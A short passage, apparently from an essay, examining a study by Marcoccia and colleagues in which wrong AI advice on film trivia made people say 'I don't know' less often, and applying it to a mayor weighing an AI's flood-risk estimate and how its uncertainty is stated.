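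This could still be sensible reliance on a good tool. Marcoccia and colleagues rule that out because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know it was wrong. If AI systems had usually given them correct answers before, it was reasonable to trust this one and to say "I don't know" less often after receiving what looked like good information. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right. The questions were also film trivia with a few cents at stake, not a decision about a town.

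Even so, the results suggest that if the mayor's AI tells her "8.5%", she may stop thinking of the flood as unpredictable, and not ask about the nursing home or look for a plan that works at both 2% and 15%. The researchers didn't vary how much doubt the AI expressed, so we don't know whether "between 2% and 15%, because the two weather models give different estimates" would have made people more willing to say they didn't know.
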